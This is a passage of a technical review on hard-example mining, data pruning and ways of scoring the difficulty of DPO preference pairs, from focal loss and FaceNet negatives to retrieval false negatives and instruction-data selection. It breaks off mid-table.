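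Lin and colleagues describe their focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss. A robust loss, such as the capped loss in self-paced learning, ignores examples with very large errors, which helps when many labels are wrong. Focal loss is useful when most of the data is trivial, because it nearly ignores examples with very small errors. DPO's weighting falls between the two and emphasises hard examples as much as ordinary cross-entropy does. Adding a focal factor would increase that emphasis, although FocalPO reverses the factor to favour pairs the model already ranks correctly.

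### Semi-hard negatives, and how the hardest ones cause collapse

Face recognition uses a different kind of example. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph of a face into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that one can treat as a point in space. Photographs of one person should land close together and those of different people far apart. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor photograph, a positive (the same person) and a negative (someone else). Write d for the squared distance between two embeddings. The loss is

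loss = max( 0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + α )

The constant α, which they set at 0.2, is the lead that the positive must have over the negative before the loss reaches zero.

Most triplets satisfy this early in training and teach the network nothing more, so the choice of negatives matters a great deal. The obvious choice is the stranger whose embedding is closest to the anchor. Schroff and colleagues found that this could trap the network early in training in a collapsed state, where it gives every face the same embedding. They chose semi-hard negatives instead, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than α:

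d(anchor, positive) < d(anchor, negative) < d(anchor, positive) + α

Take a positive at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor.

| Squared distance to the negative | Kind of negative | Loss now | Loss after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | easy | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | semi-hard | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | hard | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A collapsed network maps every face to the same point, so all distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of α. A hard negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, so its triplet has a loss above α, and collapse lowers it. A semi-hard negative is farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin, so its triplet has a loss below α, and collapse raises it. A network trained only on hard negatives can therefore reduce its loss by collapsing, which leaves it unable to tell faces apart.

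*Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou et al., 2020) explains why gradient descent can fail to separate a very hard negative from the anchor. Networks like FaceNet rescale each embedding to length 1. The update pushes a negative away by subtracting a little of the anchor's embedding from it. If the two embeddings almost coincide, the subtraction mainly shortens the negative, and rescaling undoes the change. The update also pulls the anchor towards the positive. Since the network treats similar inputs similarly, a negative right beside the anchor moves with it.

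Their remedy is to keep the hard negatives but change the loss. Whenever the negative is closer than the positive, they drop the pull towards the positive and only push the negative away. On a dataset of hotel rooms, where photographs of one hotel vary a lot and those of different hotels can look alike, the top search result was the right hotel 29.2% of the time, up from 18.8% with semi-hard negatives. The gain was 5.5 points for cars and one point or less for birds, clothes and other products. So in at least some datasets, the hardest examples held useful information that training with the original loss didn't capture.

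The hardest negative also tends to be harder in a larger pool. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (Xu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) points to an apparent contradiction in the evidence. FaceNet had trouble with the hardest negatives in batches of thousands, while Hermans and others, using batches of 72, got their best results from the hardest negatives and saw no collapse. One likely reason is that the closest negative among a few dozen is usually much less extreme than the closest among 1,800.

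Schroff and colleagues did not search the whole training set of over 100 million photographs, partly because they expected mislabelled and badly taken pictures to dominate the hardest examples.

### When the mistakes are right answers

Text retrieval shows how much damage this can do. In dense retrieval, a network turns questions and passages into embeddings, and a search returns the passages closest to the question. Training moves each question closer to a passage that people marked as relevant and further from other passages, called negatives. Random negatives soon become too easy, so developers mine harder ones by taking top search results that nobody marked as relevant.

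Harder negatives can help. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports results on MS MARCO, a large collection of questions from Bing users. Scores were 26.1 with random negatives, 29.9 with negatives from a keyword search and 33.0 with negatives mined repeatedly using the model itself. The score is 100 times the average of 1/rank for the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. A model can score almost as high without hard negatives. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reached 32.4 with 511 random negatives per question, though with a different pretrained model.

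MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, but an average of only 1.1 are marked as relevant per question because the annotators looked at just a few candidates. Many good answers therefore have no label, and a mining rule that takes the top unlabelled results as negatives will include these false negatives. Qu and colleagues read the top unlabelled results for 100 questions and judged about 70% of them to be relevant or highly relevant. For a question about the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the top-ranked "negative" gave the correct answer, the Thompson test.

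The score was 33.3 without hard negatives and fell to 26.0 when raw ones were added. A cross-encoder, a slower and more accurate model that reads the question and the passage together, then scored the negatives for relevance. Using only the passages that scored below 0.1 raised the result to 36.4. Whether hard negatives helped or hurt thus depended on whether their labels were right.

More recent work uses language models to find the errors. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, had GPT-4o-mini screen the mined negatives of six datasets and GPT-4o check whatever it flagged. Their counts give these shares of training questions with at least one false negative:

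| Dataset | Training questions | Share with a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 67% |
| FiQA-2018 (finance) | 5,500 | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 33% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 29,096 | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 3% |

(The paper's text gives the MS MARCO share as 56%, which doesn't match its counts.) These are shares of questions, so they can't be compared with RocketQA's 70%, which is a share of top passages. In 58% of the affected questions, GPT-4o found only one false negative, usually out of 20 or more mined passages.

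Thakur and colleagues then trained the same small retriever on four versions of the data and tested it on 16 search tasks, seven of them from fields outside the training data. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages rank near the top.

| Treatment of false negatives | All 16 tasks | 7 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Discard the whole question | 0.506 | 0.423 |
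| Remove only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Relabel them as relevant | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Removing the errors helped a little, and correcting them helped more. In a 7-billion-parameter retriever, removal did not help (0.502 against 0.504), while relabelling raised the score to 0.518. Discarding whole questions slightly hurt the small model, presumably because it also discarded good examples. A filter that only drops suspicious hard examples would miss most of the improvement.

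Whether relabelling hard negatives helps depends on the labeller. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used open models to extract a possible answer from each passage and rank the answers. It relabelled passages that ranked above the original positive as positives, and dropped those that ranked below it but still contained a possible answer, because they were too ambiguous. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as labeller, an average of 1.6 of every ten hard negatives became positives and 2.2 were dropped, and the retriever's score rose from 0.508 with uncorrected data to 0.521. With the 8-billion-parameter version, 3.1 became positives and 3.9 were dropped, and the score fell from 0.508 to 0.501.

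Even the better labelling models agree only moderately with people. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.39 against human judges in the study by Thakur and colleagues, and the larger Qwen3 model scored 0.37 in the study by Choi and colleagues. For example, when a question asked which of two named magazines was about food, GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines.

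An easier precaution is to avoid the very hardest negatives, much as FaceNet did. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a report on models that search page images, describes keeping only negatives whose similarity to the question is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, any candidate at 0.76 or above is dropped. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) uses the same threshold and mixes in keyword-search and random negatives, partly because a model trained only on near-positives may fail to learn broader distinctions. The threshold can't separate a false negative from a real one with the same score, and in a comparison by Choi and colleagues it raised the average only from 0.508 to 0.511.

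### Conditions for mining to work

Hard example mining helps when the easy examples are both plentiful and redundant. Lin and colleagues measured how the loss was distributed across examples in a trained object detector. Raising γ, which controls how strongly the focal loss down-weights easy examples, to 2 concentrated nearly all the background loss on a small fraction of background regions. It had little effect on object regions, which are far fewer, and the hardest fifth of these accounted for about half their loss whatever the value of γ. The focal loss therefore worked mainly by reducing the contribution of the many similar background regions. A dataset of a few thousand varied examples lacks this redundancy, so ignoring its easy half could remove things the model still needs to practise.

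Mining also needs reliable labels, because it selects examples where the model and the label disagree, and an error in either can cause the disagreement. In detection the labels are fairly reliable. People draw boxes around the objects, and a region counts as background if it overlaps those boxes too little. Lin and colleagues also ignored doubtful regions, those whose best overlap with an object was between 0.4 and 0.5.

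Training on the hardest examples also helps only when an answer can be clearly wrong. A patch of sky is not a car, and two different people are never the same person, however alike they look. In retrieval, a passage that nobody marked as relevant may still answer the question fully or in part, and further checking can't reduce that to a clear yes or no. Preference pairs resemble retrieval more than detection in this respect, since the rejected response is often acceptable and only somewhat worse than the chosen one.

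## What has data pruning shown about which examples to keep?

Hard example mining can correct its mistakes, because an example it skips now may have a high loss later and be selected then. Data pruning discards examples before the main training run, so it can't recover one that was scored wrongly, but every later run on the pruned dataset takes less compute.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues score each example by its number of forgetting events in a training run. A forgetting event happens when the network misclassifies an example that it classified correctly the last time the example appeared in a batch. They rank examples that the network never learns as the most forgotten.

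Many training examples are never forgotten once a network has learnt them. Across five runs, these made up 92% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 31% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing the least forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 barely changed accuracy, while removing examples at random lowered it quickly. For MNIST, 80% could be removed this way. Toneva and colleagues compare the forgettable examples to those that determine the boundary of a support vector machine, because the network seems to need them and can do without most of the others.

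In a run of 200 epochs, the forgetting ranking took about 25 epochs to come close to its final order and about 75 to settle. A small network's ranking also worked for a larger one. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, found a score that works after a few epochs:

EL2N = average over several networks of ‖ p − y ‖

Here p is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, y is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, and the bars mean the length of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the first of three classes is the labelled one, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 score 0.12, and probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 score 1.21. Paul and colleagues averaged scores over ten networks because scores from a single network worked less well. Dropping the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 slightly improved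 accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 could be dropped without reducing accuracy.

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul et al.) originally reported that a score based on the size of the gradient could identify which examples to keep even before training began. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, traced that result to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues corrected it. The other main results held up.

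Keeping the very hardest examples lowers accuracy even on CIFAR-10, which has fairly clean labels. Paul and colleagues sorted the photographs by EL2N and trained on a window covering 40% of them. Accuracy rose as they moved the window towards harder photographs, but the best window left out about 500 of the hardest. After they randomised 10% of the labels, the best window left out more of them. The reason is that mislabelled photographs are among the hardest to learn. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in an earlier study, the mislabelled photographs became the most forgotten, and the network forgot every one of them at least once or never learnt it.

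### When to keep the hard examples and when the easy ones

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out how the best choice depends on how much data there is to start with. Their theory uses a perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. A "teacher" perceptron labels P random inputs, each a list of N numbers, and a "student" tries to recover the teacher's weights from those labels. Pruning takes four steps:

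1. Train a probe perceptron briefly on all the data.
2. Compute each example's margin, which is its label times the probe's total. A large margin means an easy example.
3. Keep a fraction of the examples, either those with the smallest margins or those with the largest.
4. Train a new student on what remains.

Suppose for now that the probe ranks the examples exactly as the teacher would. If there are many examples per weight (P/N is large), keeping the hard ones does much better than keeping a random subset. If there are few, keeping the hard ones does worse than keeping a random subset, and the student should train on the easy ones.

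The reason is geometric. The teacher's weights define a direction, and its decision boundary is the surface at right angles to it. If a student has already located the boundary to within 5 degrees, every boundary within that range gives the same label to an input 40 degrees away, so the label adds no information. The label of an input 2 degrees away may rule out a good share of those boundaries. In a large dataset, most examples soon become uninformative in this way.

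A student with very little data doesn't yet have even a rough estimate of the teacher's direction. One crude estimate is the sum of all the inputs, after reversing those labelled −1. Each input then contributes its margin in the teacher's direction and random noise in all the others. Inputs near the boundary contribute almost pure noise, so a small set of them is little help in estimating the direction. Easy inputs have larger margins, so they give at least a coarse estimate.

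With a perfect ranking of examples and plenty of data, pruning brings large gains. The error of a perceptron normally falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, so halving it takes twice the data. If the developer keeps a smaller and smaller fraction as the original dataset grows, the error falls at least exponentially in the number of examples kept. At any fixed fraction, the error eventually goes back to falling as slowly as it does without pruning.

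These gains depend heavily on the probe. If its direction differs from the teacher's, the examples closest to the probe's boundary may be far from the teacher's boundary. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that when the two directions are 10 degrees apart, pruning a very large dataset below 24% of its size brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. A probe that is 20 degrees off still agrees with the teacher on 89% of inputs, so aggressive pruning can fail to bring further gains even when the probe is fairly accurate.

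The theory describes a linear classifier with random inputs, so its success on real networks is somewhat surprising. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with EL2N as the difficulty score, the best examples to keep also switched from easy to hard as the initial dataset grew. Pretraining allowed much heavier pruning. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection performed as well after fine-tuning on only 10% of CIFAR-10 as after fine-tuning on all of it.

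ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was a harder test. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten scores on it, including forgetting and EL2N. Most beat random pruning, but only a few matched the full dataset's accuracy after discarding about 20% of the data. The best older score measures how much including an example in the training set raises the chance of classifying it correctly, which takes a great deal of computation. A new score that needs far less computation did about as well as long as at least 70% to 80% of the data was kept. It clusters the images by their embeddings, without using labels, and counts an image as hard if it lies far from the nearest cluster's centre. Pruning with any of the scores made the classes more unequal in size, which hurt accuracy, so the researchers added a rule that partly rebalanced them.

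### Wrong labels and imperfect scorers

The labels from Sorscher's teacher are always correct. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, allow for labelling errors by using three directions: the truth, a labeller and a pruner, where the labeller and pruner may each be tilted away from the truth. They prove that with abundant data, an excellent pruner and a fixed fraction to keep, it is best to keep the hard examples if the labeller is also excellent and the easy ones if it isn't. A tilted labeller mislabels only the inputs between its own boundary and the true one, so its errors cluster near the true boundary, where the hard examples are.

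They also compared keeping hard examples with keeping random ones in four settings, with a lot of data or a little and with good labels or poor ones. Keeping everything gave the lowest error in three of the four. Heavy pruning helped only when data was abundant and the labels were good. On ImageNet, they had a model label the images and then select among them. Keeping easy images worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

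Their account of language models is less convincing. In one project, s1, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition after fine-tuning on 1,000 selected problems, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on the full set of 59,000. On the competition's hardest questions, however, scores in other experiments rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues explain the difference by treating the model as a good labeller for ordinary problems and a poor one for the hardest. But a larger model wrote the solutions in these datasets, so the quality of the labels didn't depend on the model being trained. The results for hard questions also mix data from several sources.

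Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, calculates that if the labels and the pruner are perfect and examples far outnumber dimensions, the best subset has only about twice as many examples as there are dimensions, all close to the decision boundary. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 examples, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% when training on everything and 0.23% when training on the best 2,000. When examples are scarce, a perfect pruner should keep the easiest 54%, and an uninformative one should keep everything.

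The tenfold improvement has two caveats. First, the student uses a squared loss, so its error falls only as the inverse square root of the dataset's size, whereas the perceptron in Sorscher's theory already achieves the faster rate without pruning. Second, perfect pruning requires knowing the true boundary, and anyone who knew it would not need to train the student.

### Telling the unlearnt from the unlearnable

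A high loss can mean that the model hasn't learnt an example yet or that nobody could learn it. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, try to separate the two by following each example through training. They record its confidence, which is the average probability that the model gives to the labelled answer across epochs, and its variability, which is the standard deviation of that probability. Three invented examples over four epochs show the regions of the resulting map:

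| Probability of the labelled answer | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.04 | easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | hard to learn |

Dataset Cartography mapped four datasets and found that ambiguous examples were the useful ones for high performance, easy ones helped optimisation, and hard-to-learn ones were often errors. The map cannot distinguish those errors from correct examples that the model never manages to fit, because both would land in the same region.

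Reducible holdout loss, the method of Mindermann and colleagues, brings in a second model. They ask which example, if the learner trained on it now, would most lower the loss on held-out data. Trying every candidate would be far too slow, but a rearrangement with Bayes' rule and some approximations turn the question into a subtraction:

reducible loss = current model's loss − loss of a model trained only on held-out data

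The second term estimates how much of the loss would remain after learning from other data of the same kind. The learner trains on the examples with the largest difference between the two terms.

| Example | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mislabelled | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Learnable but not yet learnt | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

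Hard example mining would choose the mislabelled example, since it has the highest loss. Self-paced learning would begin with the redundant one. Subtracting the held-out model's loss from the learner's ranks the learnable example far above both. This difference, the reducible loss, changes during training, unlike a pruning score. Once the learner's loss on the learnable example falls to 0.3, the same as the held-out model's, its reducible loss is zero and other examples are chosen instead.

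The gap between the methods is widest when labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomised, selecting by the highest loss reached 28% accuracy, random selection 85% and reducible loss 91%. On Clothing-1M, a million photographs scraped from the web, reducible loss needed about 18 times fewer training steps than random selection to reach the same accuracy, averaged over several networks. The held-out model was only 62% accurate, but it was still useful for selection because even a good model trained on correctly labelled data can't predict a wrong label. Reducible loss also counts against correct examples of rare kinds, because the held-out model has hardly seen them.

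However, counting steps overstates the method's savings. On Clothing-1M, the method reduced arithmetic operations by a factor of 2.7 when those used for the held-out model are included.

### Random choice as a baseline for instruction data

Whether selecting examples saves compute depends on how much of the work is counted. Reducible loss, for example, requires training the held-out model, running it over the whole dataset, and scoring candidates at each training step. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested efficient training methods on language models, counted only the scoring because many runs can share the other two. For a developer who fine-tunes a model only once, all three count.

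Scoring can quickly use up the compute that pruning saves. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) also uses the earlier three-to-one ratio between the compute needed to train on an example and to score it. At that ratio, a developer who scores 100,000 examples with the model itself and trains once on the best 10,000 uses 100,000 units of compute for scoring and 30,000 for training. The same 130,000 units would be enough to train on about 43,000 random examples. If the scoring model is a fifth of the size, the total falls to 50,000 units, enough for about 17,000 random examples.

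Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, compared selection methods across several tasks and compute budgets and found that many of the more powerful methods were almost never the best use of compute. Scoring by perplexity was worth the compute only when the trained model was about five times as large as the scoring model. For gradient-based scoring, the ratio was ten.

Even ignoring the compute needed for scoring, difficulty is a poor guide to selecting instruction data. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on subsets of three question-answering datasets. They tried selecting examples by five difficulty scores, including perplexity and cartography's confidence and variability. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best.

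Their explanation is coverage. They grouped each dataset into clusters by the model's internal representations and measured how far the mix of clusters in each subset departed from that of the full data. Random subsets departed least, and the larger the departure, the lower the accuracy (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Paul and colleagues had suspected the same cause when accuracy on image data dropped sharply at extreme pruning levels. Pandia and colleagues therefore tried taking one random example from each of many small clusters. On the question-answering data, this did about as well as random selection. They then moved to 50,000 examples from the much more varied Tülu 3 instruction data:

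| Way of choosing | Reasoning, 1% kept | Reasoning, 25% kept | Code, 1% kept | Code, 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance of gradients | 45.7 | 48.3 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Highest variability | 7.5 | 47.9 | 14.9 | 30.6 |
| Highest perplexity | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Lowest confidence | 45.2 | 48.0 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| Random | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| One from each cluster | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
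| Whole dataset | 48.5 | | 45.9 | |

With only 500 examples, some difficulty scores chose subsets that ruined the model's answers. With 12,500, the selection method hardly mattered for reasoning, but on code every difficulty score did at least five points worse than random selection. Sampling from clusters wasn't always best. With 5% of the data, the most variable examples gave the best reasoning score (49.7) and random ones gave the best code score (36.5). No subset came close to the whole dataset on code. Still, coverage seems to be what matters, because choosing the example with the highest perplexity within each cluster did no better than choosing one at random.

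Apart from perplexity, all of these difficulty scores require training on the full dataset first, so a developer can't tell which half to discard until after the training run that pruning was meant to avoid. Sampling from clusters needs one pass over the data and no training.

Some selection methods beat random choice. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports a method that outperformed random selection and the other methods tested when each chose 10,000 examples. It beat the best of them by about 2% to 3% on one model and 1% to 2% on another. The comparison doesn't account for the resources needed to choose the examples. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) study the easier problem of choosing data for a known target task, given a few examples of it. Gradient-based selection often did best on average when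 the selection budget was small, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew. They also criticise papers in this area for often omitting the model's score before any fine-tuning, which makes it hard to tell how much the selected data contributed.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) provides the best evidence for selection at scale. It tested selection methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples and counted the compute spent on selection. Many methods got worse as the pool grew. One method, which compares examples by a language model's internal representations, beat random selection by an average of two points when choosing hundreds of thousands of examples or more, and used less compute overall.

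Mixing random examples with selected ones can also help. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared taking only the top-scoring examples with taking half from the top and half at random. The mixture did better in three of five instruction-tuning set-ups. One likely reason is that the scores measure what an example adds to a random pool, so they become less accurate when the training set contains only top-scoring examples.

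## How is the difficulty of a preference pair measured?

Most pruning scores measure how far a prediction falls from one correct label, but a preference pair contains only two responses and a claim that one is better. Researchers have measured a pair's difficulty by how far apart a judge rates the two responses, how readily a model learns to prefer the chosen one, how strongly an already aligned model prefers it, and how close the learner's own answer comes to the chosen response.

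### The gap between a judge's ratings

Developers often build preference datasets by having a language model rate several answers to each prompt. A higher-rated answer becomes the chosen response and a lower-rated one the rejected response. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reuse those ratings:

rating gap = rating of chosen − rating of rejected

A pair counts as hard when the gap between its two responses' ratings is small. The ratings come with the dataset, so computing the gap takes almost no extra work. The gap doesn't depend on the model being trained, so it doesn't need to be recomputed during training, but it also doesn't capture differences in how hard a pair is for different models.

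Ratings are coarse, so many pairs tie. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs, 7,387 have a rating gap below 0.5. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest gap in the data, so the judge presumably rated both responses in each of these pairs equally, and its scores can't be used to pick the better one.

Some methods compare only the ratings of answers to the same prompt. Curri-DPO, an earlier curriculum method, ranks four answers to each prompt and pairs the best with the worst (easy), the third-best (medium) and the second-best (hard). Kumar and colleagues object that an "easy" pair from one prompt may be much harder than a "hard" pair from another.

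### Learned step and validation loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, start from the order in which a model learns the pairs. A pair's learned step is the point in DPO training after which its implicit reward margin m stays above 0.4:

learned step = smallest t such that m > 0.4 at every step after t

They compute the score on held-out pairs, so it doesn't depend on when a pair came up in training. The threshold, a margin of 0.4, corresponds to only a 60% probability that the chosen response wins. At the β of 0.01 they used in training, reaching that margin means raising the chosen response's lead by 40 units of log-probability relative to the reference model.

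Finding the learned step means checking every pair after every update, which is too slow for a whole dataset. Their cheaper substitute is validation loss:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train one copy of the starting model on each half with DPO.
2. Score each pair with the copy that didn't train on it: validation loss = −log sigmoid(m).
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.

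A pair counts as hard if it has a high loss under a second model, trained from the same starting point as the learner but on half the data. The learner's own loss can't distinguish hard pairs from easy ones before training, because its margin is zero on every pair.

Six runs on half the data add up to three full passes before the real training begins. Gao and colleagues estimate that reproducing their method on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 8 hours on one H100 GPU. Pang and colleagues report that computing the losses takes 20 minutes on eight H100s, while a DPO run on the full dataset takes 40 minutes. At that speed, the six runs would take about two hours, so the 20-minute figure probably excludes them.

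Validation loss is measured with a fully trained model, so it depends less on the learner's first few steps than a score taken at the start does. It still doesn't change as the learner improves, and a developer who changes the starting model should compute it again. Gao and colleagues found that pairs that were easy for a smaller Qwen model were mostly easy for a larger one too, but a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the difficulty order from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own.

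### The implicit reward gap of another model

Qi and colleagues avoid the extra training by using an existing aligned model. Their implicit reward gap is the DPO margin m, computed with that model's probabilities after preference training (p) and before it (q). They treat pairs with small gaps as hard. Validation loss rises as m falls, so if both measures come from the same model, the pairs with the highest losses are also the ones with the smallest gaps. Gao and colleagues discard the pairs they rank as hardest, while Qi and colleagues keep them.

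The main experiments used an aligned version of Llama-3-8B to score the pairs, and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Scoring takes four forward passes per pair, because each of the two responses goes through two models. On Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 pairs, scoring every pair and training on the hardest 10% took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full set. Training on a tenth of the data should take about 13 minutes, so scoring probably took about 70, more than half as long as training on the full set. Developers save more time if they reuse the selection.

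The scoring model never changes, so its scores don't age. They may, however, be a poor fit for the learner from the beginning.

### The distance from the learner's own answer

Kumar and colleagues designed their score for safety data, where the chosen response is safe and the rejected one unsafe. They sample one answer from the learner before training. A small sentence encoder then turns that answer and both stored responses into embeddings. Cosine similarity (written cos) compares two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction:

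embedding margin = cos(own answer, safe response) − cos(own answer, unsafe response)

A large margin means an easy pair. This score depends on an answer the learner wrote, whereas the implicit reward gap and validation loss depend on the probabilities of two stored texts. The score is rough because Kumar and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, so a second answer could give the same pair a different score. The encoder also reads only the first 256 tokens of answers that can run to 512. Kumar and colleagues expect this to matter little because the safety-relevant content usually comes early.

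The most time-consuming step is generating an answer to each of roughly 11,000 prompts, which is slower than scoring stored text because the model produces one token at a time. This step is repeated for every model trained.

This score can quickly become outdated during training. The experiments start from models whose safety training has been removed, which gave harmful answers to 73% to 94% of the prompts in three safety benchmarks. After ordinary DPO, the rate was below 50% on every benchmark. Many of the answers used to compute the scores were therefore no longer typical of the model by the end of training, but the ranking stayed the same.

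### One pair, scored four ways

Suppose a user asks what to put in the food of a neighbour's barking dog to make it sleep. The chosen response warns that this could kill the dog and suggests talking to the neighbour. The rejected one names a sedative. The scores might come out as follows:

| Score | Whose state it measures | Invented value | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | a judge of general quality | 7.0 − 6.5 = 0.5 | hard |
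| Validation loss | a sibling trained on half the data | m = 0.01 × (20 + 40) = 0.6, so the loss is 0.44 | easy |
| Implicit reward gap | an outside model aligned mostly for helpfulness | 0.1 × (−5 − 10) = −1.5 | very hard |
| Embedding margin | the learner before training | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | easy |

These values could all be correct. The judge rated both answers as clear and well written. Training on many similar requests raised the sibling's log-probability for the chosen response by 20 and lowered it for the rejected one by 40. The outside model's training favoured direct answers, so its log-probabilities moved the other way. The learner's response happened to suggest talking to the neighbour. If it had named a drug instead, the learner's margin might have been −0.25, and the pair would have moved towards the hard end.

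### How stable is the order?

Measuring a pair's difficulty would be of little use if it changed with every training run. Gao and colleagues tested whether it does on 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten different subsets of the data each, for 40 runs in total, and recorded each pair's learned step in every run. The models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs, much as Wu and colleagues had found for image classifiers.

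Validation loss gave nearly the same ranking as the learned step. For the four models, the rank correlations between the two averaged scores were 0.926, 0.923, 0.934 and 0.928, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Validation loss agrees with the learned step closely enough to be a good shortcut for it, but this agreement is weaker evidence that either one measures difficulty in a wider sense. Both come from the same margin under the same kind of training, so a pair whose margin passes 0.4 early will usually end with a high margin and a low loss. Averaging over runs also removes noise that would lower the correlation between single runs. And a stable order across runs doesn't show why a pair is hard, since a pair with a wrong label would be hard to learn in every run too.

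### Do different scores agree?

Difficulty scores computed from the same quantity tend to agree across models. *Less is More* (2025) found a strong correlation between the implicit reward margins from Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues got similar training results whether they took scores from Llama, Gemma or Tülu models. They infer that the rankings were consistent, though different subsets of the data could also have produced similar results.

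Agreement is much weaker between the scores of a judge or reward model and the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model. *Less is More* reports a notably weak correlation between implicit margins and those of external reward models, and found pairs with high implicit margins and strongly negative external ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared UltraFeedback's rating gaps with the implicit reward gaps of a 3-billion-parameter Llama and found a correlation of about 0.3 for one variant of DPO.

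The evidence on whether rating gaps track validation loss conflicts. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by validation loss. GPT-4's rating gaps and a reward model's margins both overlapped heavily across the groups, with no statistically significant differences. Pang and colleagues used the validation losses released by Gao's team and reported a clear positive correlation between these losses and the rating gap. But a wide gap and a low loss are both supposed to mean an easy pair, so the correlation should be negative. Either the description has the sign wrong or the two scores rank pairs in opposite directions.

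Qi and colleagues also test their score against a baseline that they attribute to Gao and colleagues. The comparison is indirect, because the baseline they describe chooses pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues keep pairs with low validation loss. None of these comparisons includes the embedding margin, so how well it agrees with the other measures is unknown.

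Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, observe that explicit and implicit margins often contradict each other on the same data, and they use this disagreement to score pairs. Their score measures how far the model's current implicit margin is from the explicit margin that a reward model sets as the target. A pair ranks highly if its explicit margin is large but its implicit margin is still small. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* instead combines several model-dependent scores in the hope that their errors will offset one another.

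### The problem with negative gaps

Qi and colleagues use an argument about gradients to justify choosing pairs with small gaps. A pair's weight in a DPO update is sigmoid(−m), where m is the gap. They state that this weight reaches its maximum of one half at a gap of zero, but it keeps rising toward 1 as the gap becomes negative, as their next formulas show.

They also argue from uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the model's predicted preference. Entropy does peak at zero, so the two arguments favour different pairs once the gap is negative:

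| Gap m | Probability that the chosen response wins | Gradient weight | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
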